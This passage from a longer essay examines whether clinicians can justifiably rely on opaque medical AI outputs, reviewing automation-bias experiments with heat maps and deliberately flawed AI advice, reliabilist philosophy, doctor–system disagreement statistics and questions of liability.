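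Ibrahim and Hudson distinguish ordinary medical uncertainty from opacity that designers build into a system. They want an explanation to cover which clinical features drove the output, the reasoning in medical terms, and how reliable the model is for similar patients. It need not give a full account of the mathematics. In high-risk settings such as emergency triage, they would presume it unethical to use a system that can't support such an explanation. They would accept an opaque system for scheduling appointments, where an error does little harm.

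One objection is that patients may be better off with an accurate system that nobody can explain. For example, a hospital that replaced an opaque sepsis model with a readable one might miss more cases. Ibrahim and Hudson take this seriously, but reply that medicine also depends on accountability and trust, and that investigators can question a doctor about a decision.

The legal duty is also narrower than their argument, because it covers only known facts. A hospital that honestly tells the patient that nobody can explain the score has not hidden anything.

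Their case combines secrecy with complexity, and disclosing the weights probably wouldn't have solved it. But the vendor could have rerun the model with a faster heart rate. If the predicted risk had risen sharply, the hospital could have told the patient that the beta-blockers had probably hidden her illness from the software. The vendor can run this test without revealing trade secrets, and needs only the patient's original data and the version of the model in use that day. As a condition of purchase, a hospital can require the vendor to keep both and to run such tests after an incident.

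## What clinicians do with outputs they cannot trace

Clinicians usually have to act on an output before anyone can investigate it. They can go wrong by following bad advice, which is the danger of automation bias, or by ignoring good advice. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described automation bias in aviation and only later in medicine.

The FDA's guidance on letting clinicians review the basis for a recommendation rests on the assumption that people who can see the reasons for an output are more likely to notice when it is wrong. Experiments only partly support this.

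### A model with a deliberate bias

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Each clinician had two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half, chosen at random, also received heat maps.

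Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| Predictions from | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. In an example from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the model's heat map highlighted bones, which lose density with age, instead of the lungs. Clinicians know that pneumonia affects the lungs, so the map gave them a clear reason to doubt the prediction, yet some still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Jabbour explains that clinicians have to understand what a heat map shows before they can use it to catch an error.

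Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the maps did not reduce the harm from biased predictions, but their data leave this uncertain. The maps improved accuracy with the biased model by an estimated 2.3 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have made no difference or may have prevented more than half of the loss in accuracy.

### Heat maps and lung lesions

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) obtained a better result with 113 US radiologists. Each had 35 minutes to check 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions, which were present in seven. All saw the same AI score for each image, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map.

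The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of X-rays with lesions that a radiologist identified and the share of X-rays without lesions that the radiologist cleared. It was 79.1 percent without heat maps and 83.8 percent with them. Both groups identified 90.4 percent of the X-rays with lesions, so the difference came entirely from the X-rays without lesions. Radiologists without heat maps cleared about 68 percent of these, while radiologists with heat maps cleared about 77 percent, or about four fewer false alarms per radiologist.

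The heat maps seem to have made radiologists more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. They followed 82.1 percent of correct predictions with the maps and 72.4 percent without. But they overruled only 50.8 percent of wrong predictions with the maps, compared with 57.7 percent without. The effect on accuracy depends on how often the AI is right:

accuracy = p × F + (1 − p) × O

Here p is the share of predictions that are correct, F is the share of correct predictions that people follow, and O is the share of wrong ones that they overrule. Senoner and colleagues' figures imply that the AI was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays, so p is 0.9:

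- without heat maps: 0.9 × 0.724 + 0.1 × 0.577 = 0.71
- with heat maps: 0.9 × 0.821 + 0.1 × 0.508 = 0.79

If F and O stayed the same, the maps would lower accuracy once the AI was right less than about 42 percent of the time. The figures for wrong predictions are imprecise, because each radiologist had only five chances to overrule one.

In Senoner and colleagues' other experiment, 48 Siemens factory workers looked for defects in circuit boards. They overruled 96.9 percent of wrong predictions with heat maps and 86.4 percent without. Senoner and colleagues write that explanations helped experts overrule wrong predictions, but this was not true of the radiologists.

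### Brain scans and ignored advice

Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, had 125 people from ten countries look for bleeding in the head CT scans of 50 patients. Ignoring correct AI advice did more harm than following wrong advice. Each participant judged every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. The annotations made participants less likely to reject correct advice and improved their performance and confidence, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

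*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study of 50 radiologists and 75 less specialized doctors and trainees, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. Correct AI advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84. For someone who gets 75 percent of scans right alone, that would raise accuracy to about 85 percent. But this figure compares annotated advice with no AI, so it doesn't show how much the annotations added to the prediction alone.

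The advice was correct for 40 of the 50 scans each participant read, which may partly explain why ignoring it led to so many errors. A participant who rejected a fifth of the correct advice would make eight errors, while one who accepted half of the wrong advice would make five. With a less accurate AI, accepting wrong advice could easily cause more errors than rejecting correct advice.

### Automation bias among trained doctors

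Doctors trained to use AI can still show automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

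Three other doctors, who didn't know which group a participant was in, scored each participant's diagnoses, evidence and proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9 percent with error-free recommendations and 73.3 percent with flawed ones, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases in the error-free group and 76.1 percent in the other. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the differences in those cases were about twice as large.

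Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the results can't show whether it helped. The control group had error-free AI advice, so the results also can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), which announces a talk about this research, wrongly describes the control group as unassisted. In another trial by Qazi's team, 58 doctors scored an average of 71 percent with GPT-4o and 43 percent with conventional resources, according to LUMS, the university in Lahore where Qazi works. Doctors may therefore perform better overall with a language model and still be misled by its errors.

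Experience offers clinicians some protection against wrong outputs. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

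Doctors may also fail to notice that a system has become less reliable. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomized study from November 2026 in which 48 doctors classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. The researchers reduced the AI's accuracy in steps from 90 percent to zero, and the doctors' accuracy fell from about 81 to 58 percent. Only six mentioned the decline unprompted, and only 18 reported it when asked directly. Few real systems fail so completely, but these results should not reassure a hospital that expects its doctors to notice a bad update.

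One proposed remedy is to have doctors form their own opinion before they see the AI's output. In the heart-sound study, this didn't help. When the AI was always wrong, doctors who judged first were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the output first.

Evidence from ordinary practice is less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who didn't. A classifier could hardly tell them apart, which suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot's assessments. The chatbot could still have influenced particular diagnoses.

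### Telling people when to trust an output

A clinician who can't trace an output could still use information about its reliability. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways to provide this information, but its 272 participants were members of the public guessing whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI's predictions were correct for 80 percent of those people. Each participant made 40 guesses in the main task and learned after each one whether it was correct.

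| What participants received | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| Answer and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Answer, overall accuracy, and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |
| Answer and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the group without AI. Overall accuracy is the same figure for every case, so it can't help anyone decide which answers to doubt. Accuracy on similar cases can help with that decision, and a hospital could calculate it from its own records without access to the model's weights.

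*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by Gurney, Wang and colleagues, applies these results to doctors. It states that accuracy on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident, but the original data suggest the opposite. In half of the AI's errors, both the confidence score and the accuracy for similar people were misleadingly high. In those cases, the odds of following the AI were 1.9 times as high for people who saw the accuracy for similar people, and 2.8 times as high for people who saw the confidence score, as for people who saw only the AI's answer. Both kinds of information helped when they were low for a wrong answer, because people then followed the AI less often.

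The experiment is weak evidence about medicine because guessing incomes takes no special training and doctors, unlike the participants, rarely learn within seconds whether they were right. A doctor who treats a patient after a sepsis alert may never find out whether the patient would have developed sepsis.

### Why the results differ

Wrong advice does the most harm to people who would have been right without it. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary care doctors to diagnose skin conditions from photographs. Without AI, the doctors' first choice was right only 11.5 percent of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose. Wrong AI predictions hardly affected their accuracy, and the researchers describe the doctors as resilient. Medical students relied on the AI more on the same task, which is better evidence that expertise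 helps than the doctors' stable accuracy.

The 623 members of the public in the same project had an easier task, telling melanomas from harmless moles, and started at 69.7 percent accuracy. Written explanations from a language model raised their accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong. The prediction alone raised accuracy by 8.6 points when right and lowered it by 14.6 points when wrong. Xu, the lead author, says in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner".

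The form of an explanation matters too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), 101 doctors diagnosed radiology cases either without AI or with a language model's standard answer, list of possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that the step-by-step reasoning led to the best results, while the list made doctors more likely to follow wrong suggestions. However, in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, step-by-step reasoning did not undo the harm that biased answers did to less experienced doctors.

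An explanation is most useful for catching errors if it points to something people can check. The Siemens workers had a picture of a faultless circuit board beside the one they were inspecting, so they could see whether a part was missing at the highlighted spot. An annotation on a brain scan similarly shows a radiologist where to look for blood. A faint shadow on a chest X-ray is harder to judge, even when a heat map marks the right place. With the biased pneumonia model, the mistake was visible on the map, but clinicians had to realize that highlighted bones meant the model was using the wrong evidence.

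Time pressure may affect whether clinicians consult an AI. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a trial in an emergency department where tired doctors stopped opening the AI tool. But haste can't fully explain automation bias, because the doctors in Qazi's study had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and still made more mistakes when the advice was flawed.

Some of the disagreement may also come from weak studies. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies, or 15.7 percent, as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans with 82.5 percent accuracy unaided, 87.7 percent with AI predictions, and 88.5 percent with both predictions and heat maps. The increase from adding heat maps was not statistically significant.

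### Feeling, deciding and knowing

An explanation can make clinicians feel that they understand an output, help them make better decisions, or reveal the grounds for the output. It can do any one of these without doing the others.

Explanations can raise clinicians' confidence without a matching gain in accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), explanations significantly increased clinicians' trust in the system and confidence in their diagnoses, but the gain in accuracy was not significant. A later study of 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), found a significant gain in accuracy over predictions alone. In Xu and colleagues' study of primary care doctors, Grad-CAM maps and written explanations each raised confidence significantly, but neither improved accuracy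 more than the prediction alone did. With the written explanations, however, the doctors' confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues had ten sonographers estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. AI predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations raised the sonographers' confidence but not their trust in the model or their reliance on it. Individuals differed widely, and some did worse with explanations than without.

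People can make better decisions with an AI without feeling that they understand it better. Behzad and colleagues asked participants how sure they were that they understood how the AI made its suggestions. The answers did not differ significantly between groups, although some groups had made better decisions.

| Study | What the researchers measured | What this is evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Accuracy of diagnoses | Decisions |
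| Senoner and colleagues | Accuracy, and reliance on right and wrong predictions | Decisions |
| Gaube and colleagues | Accuracy, confidence, perceived usefulness, reading time | Decisions and feelings |
| Qazi and colleagues | Quality of diagnostic reasoning, accuracy of first choice | Decisions |
| Behzad and colleagues | Correct guesses, ratings of trust and understanding | Decisions and feelings |
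| Xu and colleagues | Accuracy and confidence | Decisions and feelings |

None of these measurements shows whether participants knew the grounds of an output. Qazi's team scored the evidence that doctors gave for a diagnosis, but this was the doctors' own reasoning, not how ChatGPT had reached its recommendation. Researchers could test this knowledge by asking clinicians to predict how an output would change if one finding were different, much as Xinru Wang and Ming Yin did outside medicine.

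An unfaithful explanation can still draw a clinician's attention to the right finding, so better decisions are not evidence that an explanation was faithful. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual measures, including trust, reliance and performance on the AI's task, often fail to capture when decision support is useful to clinicians. For example, a sepsis alert could be accurate but add nothing if it only repeats what the doctor already suspects.

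### What clinicians want to know

*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalyzed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The interviews suggest that many clinicians are less interested in how a model works than in how to use its output, whether it is relevant to their patient, and how it fits into their decisions. The AI experts put more emphasis on technical characteristics and performance figures. Clinicians also learned about systems by experimenting with them in practice, which gave them working knowledge that no data sheet contained.

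Sixteen interviews in one country can't show what clinicians in general want, and needs varied by role. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), most of the ten participants said they would be more likely to adopt a system for assessing the spread of cancer if it came with explanations, including how the algorithm works overall. But the Geneva panel gave low priority to how a system works overall and high priority to the factors behind a decision. All these studies recorded preferences, and the experiments above give little reason to assume that clinicians decide better with the explanations they prefer.

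The clinicians in the Dutch interviews largely left it to institutions to establish that a system was trustworthy and to decide who was accountable for it. They also said they had limited legal and organizational support when an output was uncertain or wrong.

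## Whether clinicians can justifiably rely on an output without knowing its grounds

Doctors rely on many things they can't explain, including laboratory machines, some drugs and the judgment of colleagues. Several philosophers argue that an opaque model is no different, and that a doctor can be justified in believing its output if the model is usually right. Others reply that a good average record isn't enough when the decision concerns one patient and the doctor can't check the answer.

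### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, who set out the theory in 1979, compares such a process to an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, but there is little reason to expect another good cup from a bad machine that made one by luck. This is true whether or not the person drinking the coffee knows how the machine works.

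Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, apply this idea to computer simulations and call the result computational reliabilism. On their account, a person is justified in believing a result if the belief comes from a reliable simulation, even if nobody could follow its steps. In Goldman's theory, people don't have to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do ask for evidence of this, and for reasons to trust the tests that provide it, though they admit they can't say where the chain of reasons ends. They list four sources of evidence:

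- *Verification* of the program's calculations, and *validation*, which compares its results with the real world.
- *Robustness analysis*, which checks whether models built in different ways give the same result.
- *A history* of successful and unsuccessful uses.
- *Expert knowledge*, which they consider weak on its own because an expert's views can be idiosyncratic.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning, and *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applies it to medicine. The latter's example is dose-AI, an imaginary program that calculates chemotherapy doses. If the program is reliable, medical staff are justified in trusting a dose, even if nobody can say why the program calculated that dose for a particular patient.

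Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation tools can't solve the problem of opacity. If a second program draws a heat map to explain the first, the doctor needs a reason to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque. This is a good objection to relying on untested tools, but an engineer can test a heat map by rerunning the model with the highlighted region removed from the image. Durán and Jongsma themselves count transparency as a further source of evidence that a system is reliable.

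A system's reliability doesn't mean that doctors should do whatever it recommends. Suppose an algorithm finds that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis. Two doctors both want to be safe, but one gives antibiotics immediately while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both accept the algorithm's result, so its reliability can't settle which of them is right.

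### Aspirin, lithium and clinical trials

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody fully understood. As Funer (2022) summarizes the argument in *Accuracy and Interpretability*, doctors prescribed aspirin and lithium for many years without knowing how they worked, and other treatments rested on theories that turned out to be wrong. London concludes that testing whether something works matters more than explaining it. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, quote his warning that when people put explanation above testing, "patients suffer, resources are wasted, and progress is delayed". *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* adds the example of citrus fruit, which probably saved thousands of sailors from scurvy before anyone knew why.

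A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening is strong evidence that researchers can test AI in this way. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI support. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but this difference could be due to chance.

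These results don't depend on anyone knowing why the software gave a particular mammogram its score, so a health service could be justified in adopting the system without that knowledge. However, the trial tested radiologists working with AI, so it is evidence for using the two together, but not for following the AI whenever a radiologist disagrees with it.

*Explainability in medicine* quotes two replies to the aspirin comparison. The first is that aspirin always works the same way, while many algorithms change. This matters less for models with fixed weights, although a hospital's patients and practices can still change. The second is that how an algorithm works depends on the people who build it. This reply is stronger, because a hospital can sometimes choose a readable model, whereas nobody could choose a version of aspirin with a simpler mechanism.

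*What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) develops London's comparison. A drug trial shows only that a molecule works at a certain dose, on a certain schedule and for certain patients, so a doctor has to judge whether a new patient is similar enough. Ratti and Zuchowski want designers to record the same kind of information about an AI system, including the conditions in which they built it, its performance for different groups, and its intended use. This would help a hospital judge whether a system that is reliable elsewhere will be reliable there too. Durán and Jongsma mention Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments and whose reliability differed between a New York cancer center and a Copenhagen hospital.

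### Reliable at predicting what?

A hospital also has to know what a system is reliable at predicting, because two models could both be 90 percent accurate and still predict different things. *Explainability in medicine* cites a review of models for predicting acute kidney injury, which found 44 different definitions of the condition. Most of the models were described as following the same international definition, but most interpretations of it left out urine output, the part that best predicts how patients will do. Even designers who use the full definition can label patients differently, because one may enter a patient's measured weight and another the ideal weight for someone of that age and sex.

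Ratti and Zuchowski describe a case in which a model's high accuracy meant very little. In 2020, Poore and colleagues reported that a model could detect cancer from traces of microbes in tumor samples with 95 to 100 percent accuracy. A reanalysis in 2023 invalidated the results. Databases of microbial DNA contain many mislabeled human sequences, so much of what looked like microbial DNA in the tumors was probably human. Some of the microbes the model picked out live in extreme environments, and nobody had ever found them in people.

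This case suggests that transparency can help in judging whether a system is reliable, contrary to Ratti and Zuchowski, who consider it redundant for this purpose. The list of microbes that the model had picked out was one of the clues that something was wrong. It helped to know something about what the model used, even though nobody needed to know the grounds for an individual patient's result.

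### What people want explanations for

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) argues that people usually want an explanation for some further purpose, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination, and that there may be other ways to achieve it. For example, a hospital can look for discrimination by comparing a system's errors across groups of patients. Researchers used a similar approach to discover the racial bias in the algorithm that predicted health care costs.

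Krishnan also doubts that a causal account of a network's calculation would justify its output, and compares such an account to a person responding to a question about their answer with "an account of how their neurons are firing" (quoted in Pedeferri's 2021 summary of the paper). The comparison fits a printout of every multiplication better than it fits the grounds of an output, because a doctor who learns that an order for a culture raised a sepsis score has a reason to discount the score.

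A doctor may also want an explanation to resolve a disagreement with the system about a particular patient. This is harder to do by other means, because a test on thousands of patients doesn't show whether the doctor or the system is right about this one.

### When the doctor and the system disagree

Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that if AI systems become more accurate, reliable and knowledgeable than doctors, doctors will have a prima facie obligation to align their verdicts with the systems'. "Prima facie" means that other reasons can outweigh the obligation, and they might often do so.

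Suppose a system and a doctor each judge whether 1,000 patients have sepsis. The system is right 90 percent of the time and the doctor 80 percent. Their errors are independent, meaning that an error by one does not change the chance of an error by the other.

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 720 | 180 |
| System wrong | 80 | 20 |

When the doctor and the system agree, they are right 97 percent of the time. They disagree about 260 patients, and the system is right in 180 of those cases, or 69 percent. A doctor who assumes that the system is 90 percent likely to be right in a disagreement therefore trusts it too much.

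Even the 69 percent figure combines two very different situations. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 patients have sepsis, and the system and the doctor are each as accurate for patients with sepsis as for those without it.

| Disagreement | Patients with sepsis | Patients without sepsis | System right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the system reports sepsis | 18 | 72 | 20% |
| Only the doctor reports sepsis | 8 | 162 | 95% |

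Sepsis is uncommon among these patients, so when only the doctor or only the system reports it, that report is usually wrong. If the system raises an alert and the doctor sees no sign of sepsis, the doctor is right four times out of five, even though the system is more accurate overall.

A doctor can be justified in acting on an output without being justified in believing it is correct. If a patient flagged by an alert has a 20 percent chance of sepsis, that is easily high enough to justify a blood test, because the test does little harm and untreated sepsis can kill.

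The result also depends on how many errors the doctor and the system share. If the doctor were also wrong about all 100 patients whom the system got wrong, the system would be right in every disagreement. If they were never wrong about the same patient, the system would be right in two-thirds of disagreements. A hospital could find out how often the system is right when the two disagree by recording disagreements and following up the patients, without knowing the grounds of any output.

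Explanations could help a doctor decide when to side with the system in a disagreement. In this example, always following the system gives the right answer for 900 patients. A doctor who could tell who was right in every disagreement would get 980 right, so explanations used only to settle disagreements could add at most eight percentage points. The experiments on heat maps and written explanations suggest the real gain would be much smaller.

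Funer uses the term "stalemate" for a disagreement between a doctor and a system that neither side's evidence can resolve. The doctor may have no way to confirm or refute the system's answer, but the disagreement can still be useful if it prompts the doctor to check for mistakes.

### Whether the doctor knows that the output is true

In *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue that relying on an opaque system can prevent a doctor from knowing something even when the system is right. In their example, a system predicts the risk that a patient's breast cancer will return. The doctor has evidence that the system is reliable, but can't check the prediction or rule out a malfunction, and a mistake could have serious consequences.

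Schmidt and colleagues' argument relies on the condition that a person knows something only if their belief could not easily have been false, which philosophers call safety. Someone who glances at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time has a true belief but doesn't know the time. Schmidt and colleagues argue that, from the doctor's perspective, a belief based on the system's output could also easily be false, so the doctor is lucky if it is true.

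A system with a good record is much better than a stopped clock, because it is usually right, and not by coincidence. The argument might also rule out knowledge from ordinary blood tests, since a doctor usually can't tell whether the laboratory's machine has failed on one sample. But a laboratory can repeat a surprising blood test, whereas nobody can check a prediction about cancer until years later.

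One patient's outcome may not show whether a prediction was right. If the system gives a patient a 12 percent risk of cancer recurrence and the cancer returns, the estimate may still have been correct. A hospital can check only whether the cancer returns in about 12 of every 100 patients with that score.

Knowledge may be too strict a standard, because doctors often have to treat patients before they know what is wrong. *Explainability in medicine* argues that accuracy is enough to justify treating current patients, as long as researchers keep looking for causal explanations that will improve care for future ones. *Beyond Automation*, a 2026 paper on medical responsibility, argues that the answer depends on whether a doctor can reasonably treat a probability as knowledge for a particular decision, patient and set of conditions.

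### Matching the explanation to the decision

Funer proposes that doctors need more insight into an output when a decision carries greater risks, is harder to reverse or depends more on the patient's values. They need little insight into software that detects skin cancer in photographs or suggests the best surgical approach once everyone has agreed on an operation. They need much more if software helps decide whether a patient is able to consent or whether to continue life support.

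Funer uses this distinction to answer London, arguing that taking a drug once is usually a limited decision that doctors can often correct afterward, so they don't need to know exactly how the drug works. This argument works for aspirin but not for lithium, which patients may take for years and which is toxic at doses not far above the effective ones.

Funer's standard might require less explanation for a sepsis alert than one would expect for such a dangerous condition, because most patients want to survive and a doctor can examine the patient before deciding on treatment. Funer also accepts that an emergency may justify using an opaque recommendation.

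Holm (2023) argues in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* that validation may be enough for some decisions but not for those that doctors and patients should make together. Holm discusses Bjerring and Busch's example of an opaque system that ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can tell her that the system is accurate but not why it ranked this treatment first, so in Holm's view she lacks information she needs for a shared decision.

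But she may need to know the grounds of the output less than she needs to know how long similar patients live after each treatment, what the side effects are, and how certain the figures are. Researchers could provide all of this without explaining the ranking. She should also know if the system ranks treatments only by how long patients survive, because she may care more about avoiding suffering. The designers can tell her doctor this without tracing her result. Durán and Jongsma similarly argue that doctors should be able to explain what each treatment would mean for the patient, rather than how the algorithm works, and that systems should offer several options.

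### Institutional explanations

Theunissen and Browning argue that accuracy figures and explanations of single outputs both leave out the people who design and run a system. They want these people to give clinicians an *institutional explanation* of why they should rely on the system. The explanation would cover the system's purpose, its training data, how clinicians helped to design and test it, what the designers did to prevent bias, and when audits will take place.

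One of their examples is Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease, which was about 90 percent accurate on clear, well-lit photographs. In clinics, many photographs were blurred, dark or off-center. The system did much worse on these or couldn't read them at all, and it became a burden for the nurses. The nurses might have foreseen this from a plain statement about the photographs used in testing, but not from a heat map.

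A 2020 study found that pulse oximeters often overestimated oxygen levels in people with darker skin. The case supports reliabilism in one way, because the researchers found the error by comparing readings with measurements from blood samples, without needing to explain any single reading. It also shows that a serious error can go undiscovered through a long history of use if nobody tests the device on the patients affected.

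Theunissen and Browning are less convincing about the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk. They argue that an interpretable model probably wouldn't have helped the doctors, because it would only have named asthma as the main factor. But that was enough for the original researchers, who found the problem by reading a rule about asthma.

Theunissen and Browning also describe a cancer patient whose doctors pressed her to have another round of chemotherapy because a system predicted that the treatment would make a recurrence much less likely. The doctors couldn't tell her which factors the system had considered, how its designers had trained it, which cancers it was most reliable for, or when anyone had last evaluated it. Only the first of these concerns the grounds of her result. A hospital could have asked the vendor about the other three before using the system.

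An institutional explanation applies to a whole system, so it usually can't settle a disagreement about one patient. It can help if it shows that the system performs poorly for a group that includes the patient.

### Human judgment is opaque too

Durán and Jongsma cite an argument by Zerilli and colleagues that people shouldn't demand more transparency from AI than from human decision-makers. Nobody can inspect the process in a doctor's brain that leads to a diagnosis. According to *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?*, people do expect doctors to trace their reasoning, or at least to reconstruct it afterward. But a reconstruction can be a rationalization. A doctor who recognizes pneumonia at a glance may sincerely cite a sound in the lungs that had no effect on the diagnosis.

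Questioning a doctor is useful even if the answers don't reveal how the doctor reached a judgment. If a colleague asks about the dialysis catheter, a doctor who missed it can look again and change the plan. Giving reasons also commits the doctor to claims that others can check, such as whether the lungs make the sound the doctor reported.

A sepsis score can't account for a catheter that isn't in its data. A language model can if the doctor mentions it, but accepting anything the doctor types also makes it easy to mislead. Software is in one way easier to investigate than a person, because an engineer can lower the heart rate in a patient's data, run the model again and compare the outputs. A doctor who sees the same patient twice will remember the first time.

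### Responsibility when an output is wrong

Some critics worry that opaque systems create a responsibility gap, because it seems unfair to blame a doctor for an error they couldn't have understood. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors are already responsible for how they use MRI scanners, which few of them fully understand. This reply is reasonable for the decision to use a device. But radiologists can recognize many faults in an MRI image by looking at it, and doctors can't tell that a risk score is wrong in the same way.

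A decision can be reasonable even if it turns out badly. In the example of the 1,000 patients, a doctor who always sided with the system would make 80 errors they would have avoided alone, but would avoid 180 they would otherwise have made. If courts blamed the doctor for each of the 80, doctors would have a reason to ignore a system that helps patients overall. A fairer test is whether the doctor examined the patient, used the system for its intended purpose and considered relevant facts that the system lacked.

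*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, published in March 2026, argues that a doctor could in principle also be liable for failing to use a highly accurate AI device that would probably have prevented a misdiagnosis. A court would ask whether the doctor's decision-making as a whole was reasonable in the circumstances. The paper treats opacity and poor reliability in practice as limits on any duty to use AI. The 29 compliance steps that Britain's National Health Service lists for introducing an AI system are a practical obstacle too.

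Funer doubts that a doctor can be accountable for the system's answer when the doctor's disagreement with it remains unresolved, since the answer contradicts the doctor's own conviction. The doctor still has to choose a treatment, however, and can be responsible for how carefully they make that choice.

A hospital is better placed than a clinician to test whether a system works for its own patients, and the vendor is better placed to know what changed in the latest update. If a hospital skips the test or a vendor hides a known weakness, it should bear most of the responsibility for the resulting errors. A clinician at the bedside is responsible for noticing what the system can't detect. Adam Hart had seen the catheter, so the usual accuracy of the hospital's AI would have been a poor excuse for giving the fluids.
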